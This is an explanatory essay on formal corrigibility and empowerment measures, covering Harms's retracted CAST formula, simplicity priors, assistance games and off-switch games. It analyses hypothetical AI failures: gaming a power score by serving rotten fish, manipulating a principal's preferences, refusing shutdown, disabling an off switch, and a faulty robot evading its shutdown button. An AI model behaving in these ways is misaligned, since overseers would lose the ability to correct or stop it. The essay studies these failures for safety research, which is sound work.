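Equal weighting needs a finite list of goals, and how people write that list can change what the AI does. In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that instead covers every possible goal and gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. The designers fix the weights before the AI starts work, and nothing the AI learns about its principal changes them.

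The measure is part of a larger proposal by Max Harms, who argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because almost any other useful goal gives the AI a reason to protect itself from correction. Harms offered the mathematics as a starting point, warned that it was almost certainly wrong, and advised against training an AI on it. In November 2025 Harms withdrew it after finding that it rewards terrible behaviour. But the flaw lies mostly outside the goal distribution, so the arguments for fixing the weights in advance and for favouring simpler goals are still worth considering.

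### Local power

Harms starts with one person, Alice, and one part of her life, such as her diet. Alice has power over her diet if what she wants affects what she does, and what she does affects what she eats. An earlier version of the measure compared what Alice gets by acting with what she gets by doing nothing. Under that version, an AI would get full marks if it waited for Alice to do anything at all, read her wishes from her face and then carried them out, even though it would make no difference to her diet which action she chose.

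The 2024 formula separates Alice's orders from other signs of what she wants:

**local power(x, v) = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)**

- x is Alice's environment, which includes everything that shapes her goals and also the AI's policy.
- v is the goal for which we want to know her power.
- v′ is another goal, drawn at random from a reference distribution called Q.
- d is what happens if Alice acts as someone with goal v would, while her face and other involuntary signals show goal v′.
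- d′ is what happens if both her actions and her signals come from v′.

Both outcomes are scored by v, so the difference is how much Alice gains when her order comes from v instead of from a random goal. Her overall power is her local power averaged over goals v that are also drawn from Q. An AI's empowerment score is Alice's power with that AI minus her power with an AI that does nothing.

The scores for every goal must stay within the same range, such as −100 to 100, because otherwise the goals with the largest numbers would dominate the average. A goal's scores don't have to span the whole range, since some people care very little about food.

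### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's example, Alice is a queen whose goal gives pizza a score of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two foods 5% of the time. Her servants ignore her face. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time.

If Alice orders pizza, her expected score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × (−50) = 50. The same calculation gives 11.5 for ordering cake and −21.5 for ordering broccoli. Weighting these scores by how often she places each order gives 44.5. For the baseline, Harms assumes that a goal drawn from Q is equally likely to favour any of the foods. Each food is then served a third of the time, so her expected score is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

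| Servants | Order comes from Alice's goal | Order comes from a random goal | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always obey | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

With servants who read her wishes, Alice gets pizza every night and has no power over her diet. Her local power is also zero if an AI pressures her into ordering pizza regardless of what she wants, because her order no longer depends on her goal. This is a good feature in a measure of corrigibility, because an AI can't raise its score by talking the principal into giving easy orders.

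The example doesn't test simplicity weighting, however. Harms defines Q by drawing a whole number between −100 and 100 for each food, with every number equally likely, which weights about eight million goals equally. The results depend only on Q being symmetric across the three foods. With servants who always obey, Alice's local power would fall from 57 to 34 if goals that rank pizza first had 60% of the weight, and rise to 78 if goals that rank broccoli first did. Alice's dinners are the same in every case, but her power looks smaller when her tastes are common in Q, because a random order would often have pleased her anyway.

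### Why not use the principal's real goals?

Harms rejects the obvious choice for Q, which is the AI's best estimate of what Alice might want. A smaller version of the kitchen example shows why. There are two foods; Alice's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0. She prefers pizza with probability p, always orders her favourite and always gets it. If Q matches her real probabilities, her power is the chance that two goals drawn from Q differ, which is 2p(1 − p).

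If Alice is certain to prefer pizza, her measured power is zero, even though she would get cake if she asked for it, because both of the goals the formula compares are then a preference for pizza. At p = 0.9 her power is 0.18, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.5. An AI could therefore nearly triple its score, without improving the service, by giving Alice a drug that made her equally likely to prefer pizza or cake. If the servants always brought the wrong food, her power would be −2p(1 − p), and the AI would gain by making her preferences more predictable.

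Fixing Q in advance removes both incentives. If Q gives each food a weight of one half, Alice's power is 0.5 regardless of what she is likely to prefer, and the AI gains nothing by changing p.

This is a good argument for fixing the distribution, but not for basing it on simplicity, since a Q that permanently gave pizza a weight of 0.7 would remove the incentives just as well. Harms chooses simplicity because the set of possible goals is usually infinite, which rules out an ordinary uniform distribution, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

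A fixed Q also gives the AI no reason to leave Alice's goals alone. If brainwashing her somehow made her orders more effective, the AI's score would go up. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a second factor:

**corrigibility = empowerment × similarity**

Similarity compares the distribution of goals Alice is likely to have with this AI running to the distribution she would have if the AI did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms considers this factor crude. It discourages the AI from telling Alice about the history of philosophy, in case she changes her mind about something. It also discourages the AI from protecting her against propaganda, because the propaganda would have changed her goals if the AI had done nothing. The AI also needs a rough model of what people really want to calculate similarity.

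The fixed weights cause a different problem when Alice gives orders repeatedly. In Harms's one-round version of the shutdown problem, the AI waits for her order and shuts down if she asks. But with many rounds, the AI assumes each future Alice's goal is drawn from Q, whatever the evidence about her habits. Shutting down now would deprive all those future Alices of a capable servant, so the AI may refuse. For the same reason, it may refuse to spend resources that a future Alice could conceivably want. To fix this, Harms suggested putting nearly all the weight on Alice's power at the present moment.

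### Description length

The standard way to make simplicity precise comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. The description length of a goal, written K(v), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates the goal's scores. The usual simplicity weighting gives each goal a weight of

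**2^(−K(v)),**

so every extra bit halves the weight.

This works on infinite sets if no program is the beginning of another program, just as no complete phone number is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the weights then add up to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. So this method can assign weights to the endless list of stories, which couldn't be weighted equally.

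The halving is needed to keep the total weight finite. Harms writes that a goal's probability should be inversely proportional to its complexity, but taken literally, that gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity.

No program can calculate K(v) for every goal v, so designers would have to approximate it. They would also have to choose a programming language, since a goal that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. As *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every goal. This is because we can turn a program in one language into a program in the other by putting a translator of fixed length in front of it.

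The weights depend exponentially on the constant. A difference of 10 bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a difference of 100 bits by about 10³⁰. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. That difference hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it could be most of the description of a goal like "keep the plot as a garden". Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that the possible constants are so large that they play a major role in practice.

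When simplicity weights are used for prediction, the choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes, because evidence corrects a bad starting point. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an agent that chooses actions has no such guarantee. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. For any computable policy, they construct a language in which it takes very few bits to describe a world that punishes any departure from that policy for ever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

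Leike and Hutter also examine an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, which closely resembles power under simplicity weighting. They can bring AIXI's score as close as they like to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy as close as they like to the maximum, by changing the language used to measure simplicity.

Their languages are contrived, and nobody would choose one by accident. So the result shows that calling a distribution "simplicity-weighted" guarantees very little, but it doesn't show that ordinary languages lead to disaster. Still, Harms's Q lacks the protection that predictors get from learning. The designers deliberately keep Q fixed, so any bias in the language is permanent.

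Researchers have looked for a neutral language without success. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank computers by how hard it is for other computers to emulate them, expecting unnatural ones to be hard to emulate. He proved that the probability distribution this needs doesn't exist, and argued that every other attempt to remove the constant must fail too. Another idea is to accept only languages with a short translator into some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this moves the choice to the reference language. According to *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), properties that would make one language inherently better than another haven't been found, though certain symmetries are candidates.

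*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests the more practical step of arguing about the encoding scheme instead, because it's easier to tell whether an encoding is natural. For goals, that would mean agreeing on which features of the world get short names.

### Are simple goals like human goals?

Weighting goals by simplicity has one clear advantage over weighting them equally. There are vastly more possible goals about the exact positions of air molecules than about gardens, so equal weighting would put most of the weight on goals about air. Simplicity weighting gives those goals almost no weight, because specifying the position of each molecule takes an enormous number of bits.

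Which goals count as simple still depends on which concepts the language can express briefly. In a language whose basic terms refer to particles and positions, "fill the room evenly with gas" is a short goal and "get the two sisters talking again" is an extremely long one. In English, both are short. Designers who choose English get a more sensible distribution, but the improvement comes from the human concepts built into the language.

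Even when described in English, what a person wants overall is probably very complicated. Harms's case for corrigibility relies on this, since part of corrigibility's appeal is that it's much simpler than human values and so easier to teach to a machine. *corrigibility should be an ais only goal* (2024), a supporter's review of the proposal, agrees that corrigibility seems less complex than democracy or "human values". If human values are that complicated, Q gives realistic versions of them almost no weight.

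That may not matter much. Q is used to check whether the world responds to Alice's orders, so it doesn't have to describe her. An AI that can carry out orders based on thousands of different simple goals has to be responding to orders, and it will presumably respond to hers too.

The defence fails when the AI has to choose which orders to prepare for. Suppose an AI is deciding what to stock in Alice's kitchen, and the possible dinners, from simplest to most complicated, have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The ten simplest dinners account for 99.9% of the weight. If Alice's favourite is the fortieth, its weight is about one in a trillion, and the AI won't stock the ingredients if they cost anything. Under the neutrality axiom of Heitzig and Potham, the fortieth dinner counts as much as the first. So simplicity weighting excludes absurdly detailed goals, but it's a poor guide to which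 of the remaining goals people care about.

### The retraction

*0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically" and refers readers to Harms's follow-up essay, "Serious Flaws in CAST". Five months before that essay appeared, Potham and Harms listed reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility metric among the training methods they wanted to try, and cited Harms's 2024 work for the metric.

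To see the flaw, suppose that Alice's order always reveals a goal exactly and that the AI has full control of the outcome. Write f(face, order) for what the AI brings about when her face shows one goal and her order reveals another. The formula for power becomes

**power = average over v and v′ of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].**

Harms originally expected an AI with this objective to be obedient. The positive term rewards it for satisfying the goal in the order. In the subtracted term, the AI sees only v′, so it seemed unable to do much harm to v.

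But when Alice's face and her order match, what the AI does affects its score only through the subtracted term. Face and order always match in that term. In the positive term they match only if v and v′ are the same goal, and then the two terms are equal and cancel. So the AI scores highest by making the outcome when they match as bad as possible according to the goals with the most weight in Q. With a real person, face and order nearly always match, because people mostly ask for what they want.

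Suppose there are three equally weighted possible goals, each of which assigns 100 to one dish (pizza, cake or broccoli), 0 to the other two and −100 to rotten fish. If the AI always obeys, it scores 100 − 0 = 100 whenever v and v′ differ, which happens two times in three, so Alice's power is 66.7. Now suppose the AI obeys when her face and order disagree but serves rotten fish when they agree. It then scores 100 − (−100) = 200 whenever v and v′ differ, and Alice's power doubles to 133.3, even though the real Alice, who wants pizza and orders it, always gets rotten fish.

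### How much of this is the distribution's fault?

Changing the weights doesn't help here. If the pizza goal has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, v and v′ differ 34% of the time. Because the minus sign is still there, Alice's power doubles again, from 34 with the obedient AI to 68 with the one that serves rotten fish.

The distribution determines which outcome the AI considers worst. The average score of an outcome d over all the goals in Q is V̄(d). When face and order match, the AI looks for an outcome with a very low V̄. Under simplicity weighting, that is the outcome that scores lowest under the goals with the shortest descriptions.

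This search finds nothing if every goal in Q has an opposite goal that has the same weight and gives each outcome the negative of its value. V̄ is then zero for every outcome, so no outcome is bad on average. Alexander and Hutter (2021) show in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that a description language can have this symmetry. They work with tasks instead of goals, and start each program with a keyword that specifies whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so a task and its opposite have equally long descriptions.

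The Q in Harms's Queen Alice example is symmetric in this way, since each food's score is as likely to be −50 as 50. With that Q, the AI even has a slight reason to bring Alice her favourite food. Her own goal cancels out of the formula, but the remaining goals include its exact opposite, and the AI gains by frustrating that opposite goal.

Relying on this would be unwise. Each goal in the example has a weight of about one in eight million, so the AI has very little reason to serve her favourite. If broccoli's average score were 0.0001 points below that of the other foods, the AI would serve broccoli every night, whatever she ordered. A symmetric Q must also give a love of torture the same weight as a hatred of it.

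The subtraction causes a milder problem even if the AI can't see Alice's face. The AI then responds to an order that reveals goal w by choosing the outcome with the highest value of

**w(d) − V̄(d).**

It favours things that Alice likes more than the average goal in Q does. Suppose Alice gives pizza 80 and cake 75, while the averages over Q are 60 for pizza and 20 for cake. Subtracting the averages leaves 20 for pizza and 55 for cake, so Alice gets cake even though she ordered pizza. Here the distribution does contribute to the error, because different averages would have got her the pizza. Harms noticed a version of this problem in 2024 and called it somewhat worrying.

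### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term and use the average of v(d) alone. Harms also considers keeping the subtraction but drawing a third goal, so that in the subtracted term Alice's face and her order come from different random goals. The AI then gains nothing by treating a match specially. The three-goal kitchen gives these scores:

| AI's policy | Original formula | Subtraction dropped | Third goal added |
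|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 66.7 | **100** | **66.7** |
| Read her face and ignore her order | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Serve rotten fish when face and order match | **133.3** | 33.3 | 44.4 |

Both repairs put obedience first. But the version with a third goal still subtracts V̄, so an agent using it would bring Alice cake even when she ordered pizza. Harms finds this version overcomplicated and doubts that it captures what power means.

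Dropping the subtraction makes the weights matter in a different way, because the AI now relies on Q whenever an order is unclear. Suppose Alice mumbles an order that fits the pizza goal and the cake goal equally well. If the pizza goal's description is two bits shorter, that goal has four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2. Serving pizza then scores 80 on average and serving cake scores 20, so the AI serves pizza. In a language where the cake goal's description is two bits shorter, the AI would serve cake. The invariance theorem easily allows such a difference between languages.

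The AI could also ask Alice to repeat herself. That would score 100 minus the points lost to the delay, so the AI asks when the delay would lose it fewer than 20 points. If the pizza goal were ten bits shorter than the alternative, guessing would score 99.9, and the AI would ask only when the delay would lose it less than 0.1 points. The more unequal the weights are, the less often the AI checks what its principal meant.

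Harms's more serious worry is that an AI with an ambiguous order might start accumulating power while it waits for clarification, which a corrigible AI shouldn't do. This could happen if most of the weight in Q is on goals that are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, as many goals are. The AI would still have a reason to help its principal give clearer orders, since clear orders raise its score. Harms doesn't find that reassuring enough and recommends discarding the whole formalism except as a cautionary tale.

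One reader suggested keeping the version without the subtraction and replacing simplicity with a distribution learned from the short-term goals people tend to have. An AI would then respond to a mumbled order with something people often want, instead of something with a short description. The AI would still gain nothing by changing what Alice wants if the designers froze the distribution after learning it, but if it kept updating on Alice, the AI could again affect its score by changing her goals.

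## Learning the distribution from the principal

An AI that puts fixed weights on people's possible goals can neglect things they want every day. Under simplicity weighting, Alice's favourite dinner got almost no weight because thirty-nine other dinners had shorter descriptions. An AI that learned its weights from people's orders would stock the dinners they eat rather than ones nobody wants.

How finely the designers divide up the goals also matters less with learned weights. Under equal weighting, splitting music into seven entries gave it seven times the weight of sport. If half the people in a town want music, learned weights give those seven entries half the total weight, because the weights depend on how many people have each goal.

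The drawback is that the AI now acts on a belief about what its principal wants. In the town with one vacant plot, the AI built the library itself once its confidence that the principal wanted a library exceeded the principal's 0.75 chance of building successfully. Researchers have mostly studied this trade-off in assistance games.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's goal, which only the human knows. Both players know the prior, the distribution over possible goals before anyone acts. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

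The robot's belief about the goal is a learned distribution, which it updates by Bayes' rule. After each human action, the robot multiplies the weight of every goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose a man who walks to the bakery is equally likely to want bread, exercise or a chat. He takes the long way round, which he would do 80% of the time if he wanted exercise and 10% of the time otherwise. The weight on exercise rises from one third to 0.8.

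The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward. This objective gives no weight to the human's power for its own sake, so the robot leaves a decision to the human only if it expects a better result that way.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a robot would let a human turn it off. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

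A rational human who knows U stops the plan exactly when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is therefore

**gain = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0).**

The robot's expected gain from leaving the switch alone is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. For example, suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because the human blocks the plan when it's bad. So the robot gains 7 − 4 = 3 by leaving the switch alone.

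People also press the wrong button sometimes. If the robot's confidence in the plan is p (at least one half) and the human errs with probability e, the gain in this example becomes 10 × (1 − p − e).

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time | Human errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 95% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

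The robot waits only if the human's error rate is below the chance that the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is very unreliable.

Their main calculations use a bell curve for the robot's belief about U. With a rational human and a plan worth 1 on average, the gain from waiting is 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.083 if it is 1 and 0.004 if it is 0.5. So halving the uncertainty can cut the gain by a factor of twenty. For a human who makes mistakes, they prove that

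**gain = σ² × r − |μ| × c,**

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, r is how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as its value rises, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if lightning pressed the switch instead of a person. If the human's decisions have nothing to do with U, r is zero and the robot never gains by waiting.

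Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about the principal's goals, because it would then be bad at choosing plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who takes the prior from market research and sells the robot to many customers. The robot is most useful on average when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

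A prior based on market research can also be correct on average and still harm people with unusual goals. Suppose 95% of customers would like the plan and customers press the wrong button 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9 on average and waiting is worth 8.5, so the robot bypasses the switch. The other 5% of customers then get −10, although 90% of them would have stopped the plan if the robot had waited.

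Newer work shows that the original result depends on the human knowing at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI helps to delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that suits the system is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and old code fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

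If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So under the best policy, the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, even though both know what the human wants. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. Carey and Everitt's proof that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should excludes such cases by assuming that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

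*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Its conclusion lists the effect of the choice of prior as a question for future work.

### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot is 70% sure of its plan and the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6. If the robot could instead disable the switch, read the human's diary and shopping lists for a month, and then judge her wishes with a 5% error rate, that would be worth 6.5. The robot would therefore disable the switch while still quite uncertain.

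This is a case of the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which develops assistance games. An uncertain AI defers because it can learn from a human's corrections. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, corrections no longer have value to it. It then acts as if the average of the goals it still considers possible were a single fixed goal. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to resist shutdown now, because shutdown would stop it from using what it's going to learn.

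Making people's goals harder to infer from their behaviour doesn't help keep the AI corrigible. If a person's behaviour reveals a lot about her goal, the AI can learn the goal by watching her and then no longer needs her decisions. If it reveals very little, the AI also learns very little from seeing her reach for the off switch, so it has no strong reason to stop.

A defender of assistance games can accept all this and reply that, if the prior includes the true goal and the AI learns correctly, it will stop deferring only when it understands what people want better than their orders express it. Overriding an order would then help them, as it does with the toddler. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI ends up learning what people want, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where it doesn't.

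*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people. But every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, so people can't persuade it that they don't want any.

### When the true goal has no weight

Bayes' rule can't correct a prior that gives the true goal zero weight, because it only multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option. Half of all people would gain 2 from the risky option, and the other half would lose 50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the second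 half would gain 54.

The faulty robot always chooses the risky option, because that option looks better than both the safe option and shutdown under each of the two goals the robot considers. The robot is uncertain which goal the person has and treats a shutdown order as evidence, but the order can only shift probability between those two goals, so the robot carries on. One time in twenty, the person loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. That is more than anyone can gain from the game, so the person would be better off without the robot. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

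If the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it chooses the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify. The module should work even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

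*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves safety out of the main objective. It proves that an agent maximising the expected total of a single reward can't meet all of the 2015 corrigibility criteria in every environment where it can shut down or tamper with its reward. It instead ranks several separate rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the set of possible goals is incomplete. In their model, a human gives a robot an order in each round. The robot estimates the human's goal from all the orders so far and takes the best action for that goal. If the robot's model is correct and the human makes mistakes, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys. But it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only orders to do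 what it would have done anyway.

Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot carries out an order only if it is the best action under at least one goal in its set. For example, suppose a heating system assumes that people want a room either as hot as possible or as cold as possible. A person who asks for 19 degrees will never get it, however often she asks, because under each goal one of the extremes is better.

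In simulations where people's goals depended on ten features of each action, robots that missed some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and in some cases people would have done better with a robot that always obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the best possible performance. Including too many possible goals is therefore safer than including too few.

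The prior can make a robot less obedient. Milli and colleagues compared robots that use a prior with one that ignores the prior and chooses the goal that best explains the orders. The robot that ignores the prior follows the first order whenever any other robot in their comparison would. A robot that uses a prior may refuse a sensible first order because its prior gives too little weight to the goal behind that order.

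Milli and colleagues use this result to detect missing goals. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then checks how many of them its own method would have followed if each had come first. If the method wouldn't have followed nearly all of them, the robot's goal set probably leaves something out, so it keeps obeying. This worked in their simulations, but Carey describes a case where a similar check fails. A robot that can't tell two actions apart will conclude that it predicts the human perfectly, and then keep choosing the worse of the two. If the better one was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

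A nonzero weight on the person's true goal may still be too small if the person has only one chance to correct the AI. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One possible target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone, and that someone who wanted the second shape would also start at the side half the time. Its weight on the true shape therefore rises only from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the weight rises to 0.33, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its weight on the wrong shape, the human cannot prevent this.

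Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot read her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot then becomes certain of the true shape, provided its prior gave that shape a weight above zero. A bad prior therefore does less damage when the robot has a better model of how people communicate. But the full result requires every goal to have its own signal that the human can send without any loss, and real people don't always choose their actions to be informative.

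### Wide priors, floors and changing goals

The most direct reply to Carey and to Milli and colleagues is to start with a very wide prior. This can add little to the learning time. Suppose someone with the true goal would give a particular order 90% of the time, and someone with the rival goal would give it 10% of the time. Each such order multiplies the odds of the true goal by nine. If the true goal starts with a weight of one in a thousand, it overtakes its rival after four such orders. If it starts at one in a trillion, it does so after thirteen, but if it starts at zero, it never does. Needing thirteen orders is acceptable when a system is learning what to make for dinner, but not when it has to respond to a shutdown button.

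Assistance games can now have very large goal sets. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. But a large set can still leave out the true goal. If every goal in the set were about paperclips, for example, its size would not help people who want something else.

Language models can extend the set of possible goals during a conversation. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes goals that would explain what the user has said, removes those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds evidence from what people do, and its robot asks a question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. These systems can recover from some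 omissions, because a user who says "no, neither of those" can prompt the model to propose a new goal. But a goal that the model never proposes still has a weight of zero in practice.

Designers could also take the weights from population data, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for the set of goals. Freezing the weights would then remove the AI's incentive to change what its principal wants. The drawback, as in the market research example, is that people with rare goals would get little weight.

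Another option is to put a floor under every goal's weight. The designers can do this by mixing the learned weights with equal ones:

**weight = (1 − λ) × learned weight + λ × equal weight.**

In the town with the vacant plot, the learned weight on the library was 0.8 and the equal weight is one third. With λ above about 11%, the library's weight falls below 0.75 and the AI leaves the decision to the principal. If the learned weight were 0.99, λ would have to be above 37% for the AI to do the same.

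A floor on each goal's probability keeps correction valuable however much evidence the AI collects. But it gives the AI beliefs that the evidence doesn't support, so the AI will ask when it doesn't need to. A floor also brings back the problem of counting goals. If 10⁴⁰⁰ goals share 10% of the weight equally, each gets 10⁻⁴⁰¹, which is too little to protect a principal who has one of those goals.

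A more natural way to get the same mixture is to assume that goals can change. If the town will change its mind before it builds with probability λ, and any new goal is equally likely to be each of the three, the formula for the weights is the same, but the AI's uncertainty may now be justified. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the human a private state for each round, which can represent changing preferences. It provides efficient algorithms whose total reward comes close to a fixed fraction of the best that any joint policy could have achieved.

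An AI that expects goals to change is never fully updated, because its evidence goes out of date. That answers part of the objection. But the AI might still prefer to learn its principal's current goals by reading her diary instead of leaving the switch alone. It could also learn that she hardly ever changes her mind, and then λ would shrink towards zero unless the designers had fixed it. The assumption also doesn't help with a goal missing from the set, because the AI never expects anyone to switch to it.

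### Between an empowering agent and an assistant

In the conclusion of their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between their own approach and assistance games. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals and then form beliefs about them. In the formula for power, an expected value under these changing beliefs would replace the plain sum over goals:

**power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of w(g) × C(g)^ζ,**

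where w(g) is the current weight of goal g, and C(g) is still the person's discounted chance of attaining it. If all the weights are equal, this differs from the old formula only by a constant, so the AI ranks its actions as before. If one goal has all the weight, the AI simply makes that goal as likely as possible. Heitzig and Potham propose to set the AI's position between these extremes, a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant, by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns.

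They don't specify an update rule, but a simple one shows how this could work. Suppose that every day, letters in the newspaper move the library's weight a fraction ℓ of the way towards 1, and the expiry of old evidence moves it a fraction u of the way back towards one third. The weight settles where the two movements cancel, at (ℓ + u/3)/(ℓ + u). That is 0.67 if the rates are equal, 0.87 if learning is four times as fast as unlearning, and 0.47 if unlearning is four times as fast as learning.

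Combining this formula with their preferred value of ζ = 2 also causes a problem in the town example. Leaving the plot to the principal gives a 0.75 chance of success on every goal, so the sum is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Building the library gives a sum equal to the library's weight. The AI therefore builds the library once that weight exceeds 0.56, whereas with a plain average the weight would have to exceed 0.75. At a weight of 0.6, the AI would build the library and satisfy 60% of principals, although 75% would have got what they wanted if it had left the plot to them.

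This happens because ζ = 2 rewards reliability, and the AI is a more reliable builder than the principal. Under equal weights, this preference for reliability only made the AI offer shorter menus. Once the AI has beliefs about what people want, the preference makes it act on them sooner. A value of ζ closer to 1 would reduce this effect. With ζ = 2, the AI leaves the plot alone only if unlearning is almost twice as fast as learning, compared with 0.6 times as fast under a plain average.

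The mixed agent also has some of the weaknesses of both approaches. Its score rises if people come to want things that are easier to attain, so it has a motive to manipulate them that the purely empowering agent lacked. And when it unlearns, it drifts back towards equal weights over a list of goals, so how the designers divide up that list affects its behaviour again, more so the faster it unlearns.

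## Measures that need no weights over goals

The measures discussed so far add up a principal's prospects across many goals, so somebody has to decide how much each goal counts. Two other kinds of measure avoid that step. Non-obstruction requires that the AI not make things worse for any goal in the set. Channel capacity measures how much influence people have over what happens, without referring to goals.

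### No loss on any goal

To compare non-obstruction with an average, write Δ(P) for V_P(on) − V_P(off), the change in the principal's attainable utility for goal P when the AI is turned on. Under a goal distribution D,

**change in power = sum, over all goals P in S, of D(P) × Δ(P).**

If no Δ(P) is negative, power doesn't fall under any distribution on S. Conversely, if some Δ(P) is negative, power falls under the distribution that puts all its weight on P, because the change in power is then exactly Δ(P). An AI is therefore non-obstructive if and only if it doesn't lower the principal's power under any distribution on S.

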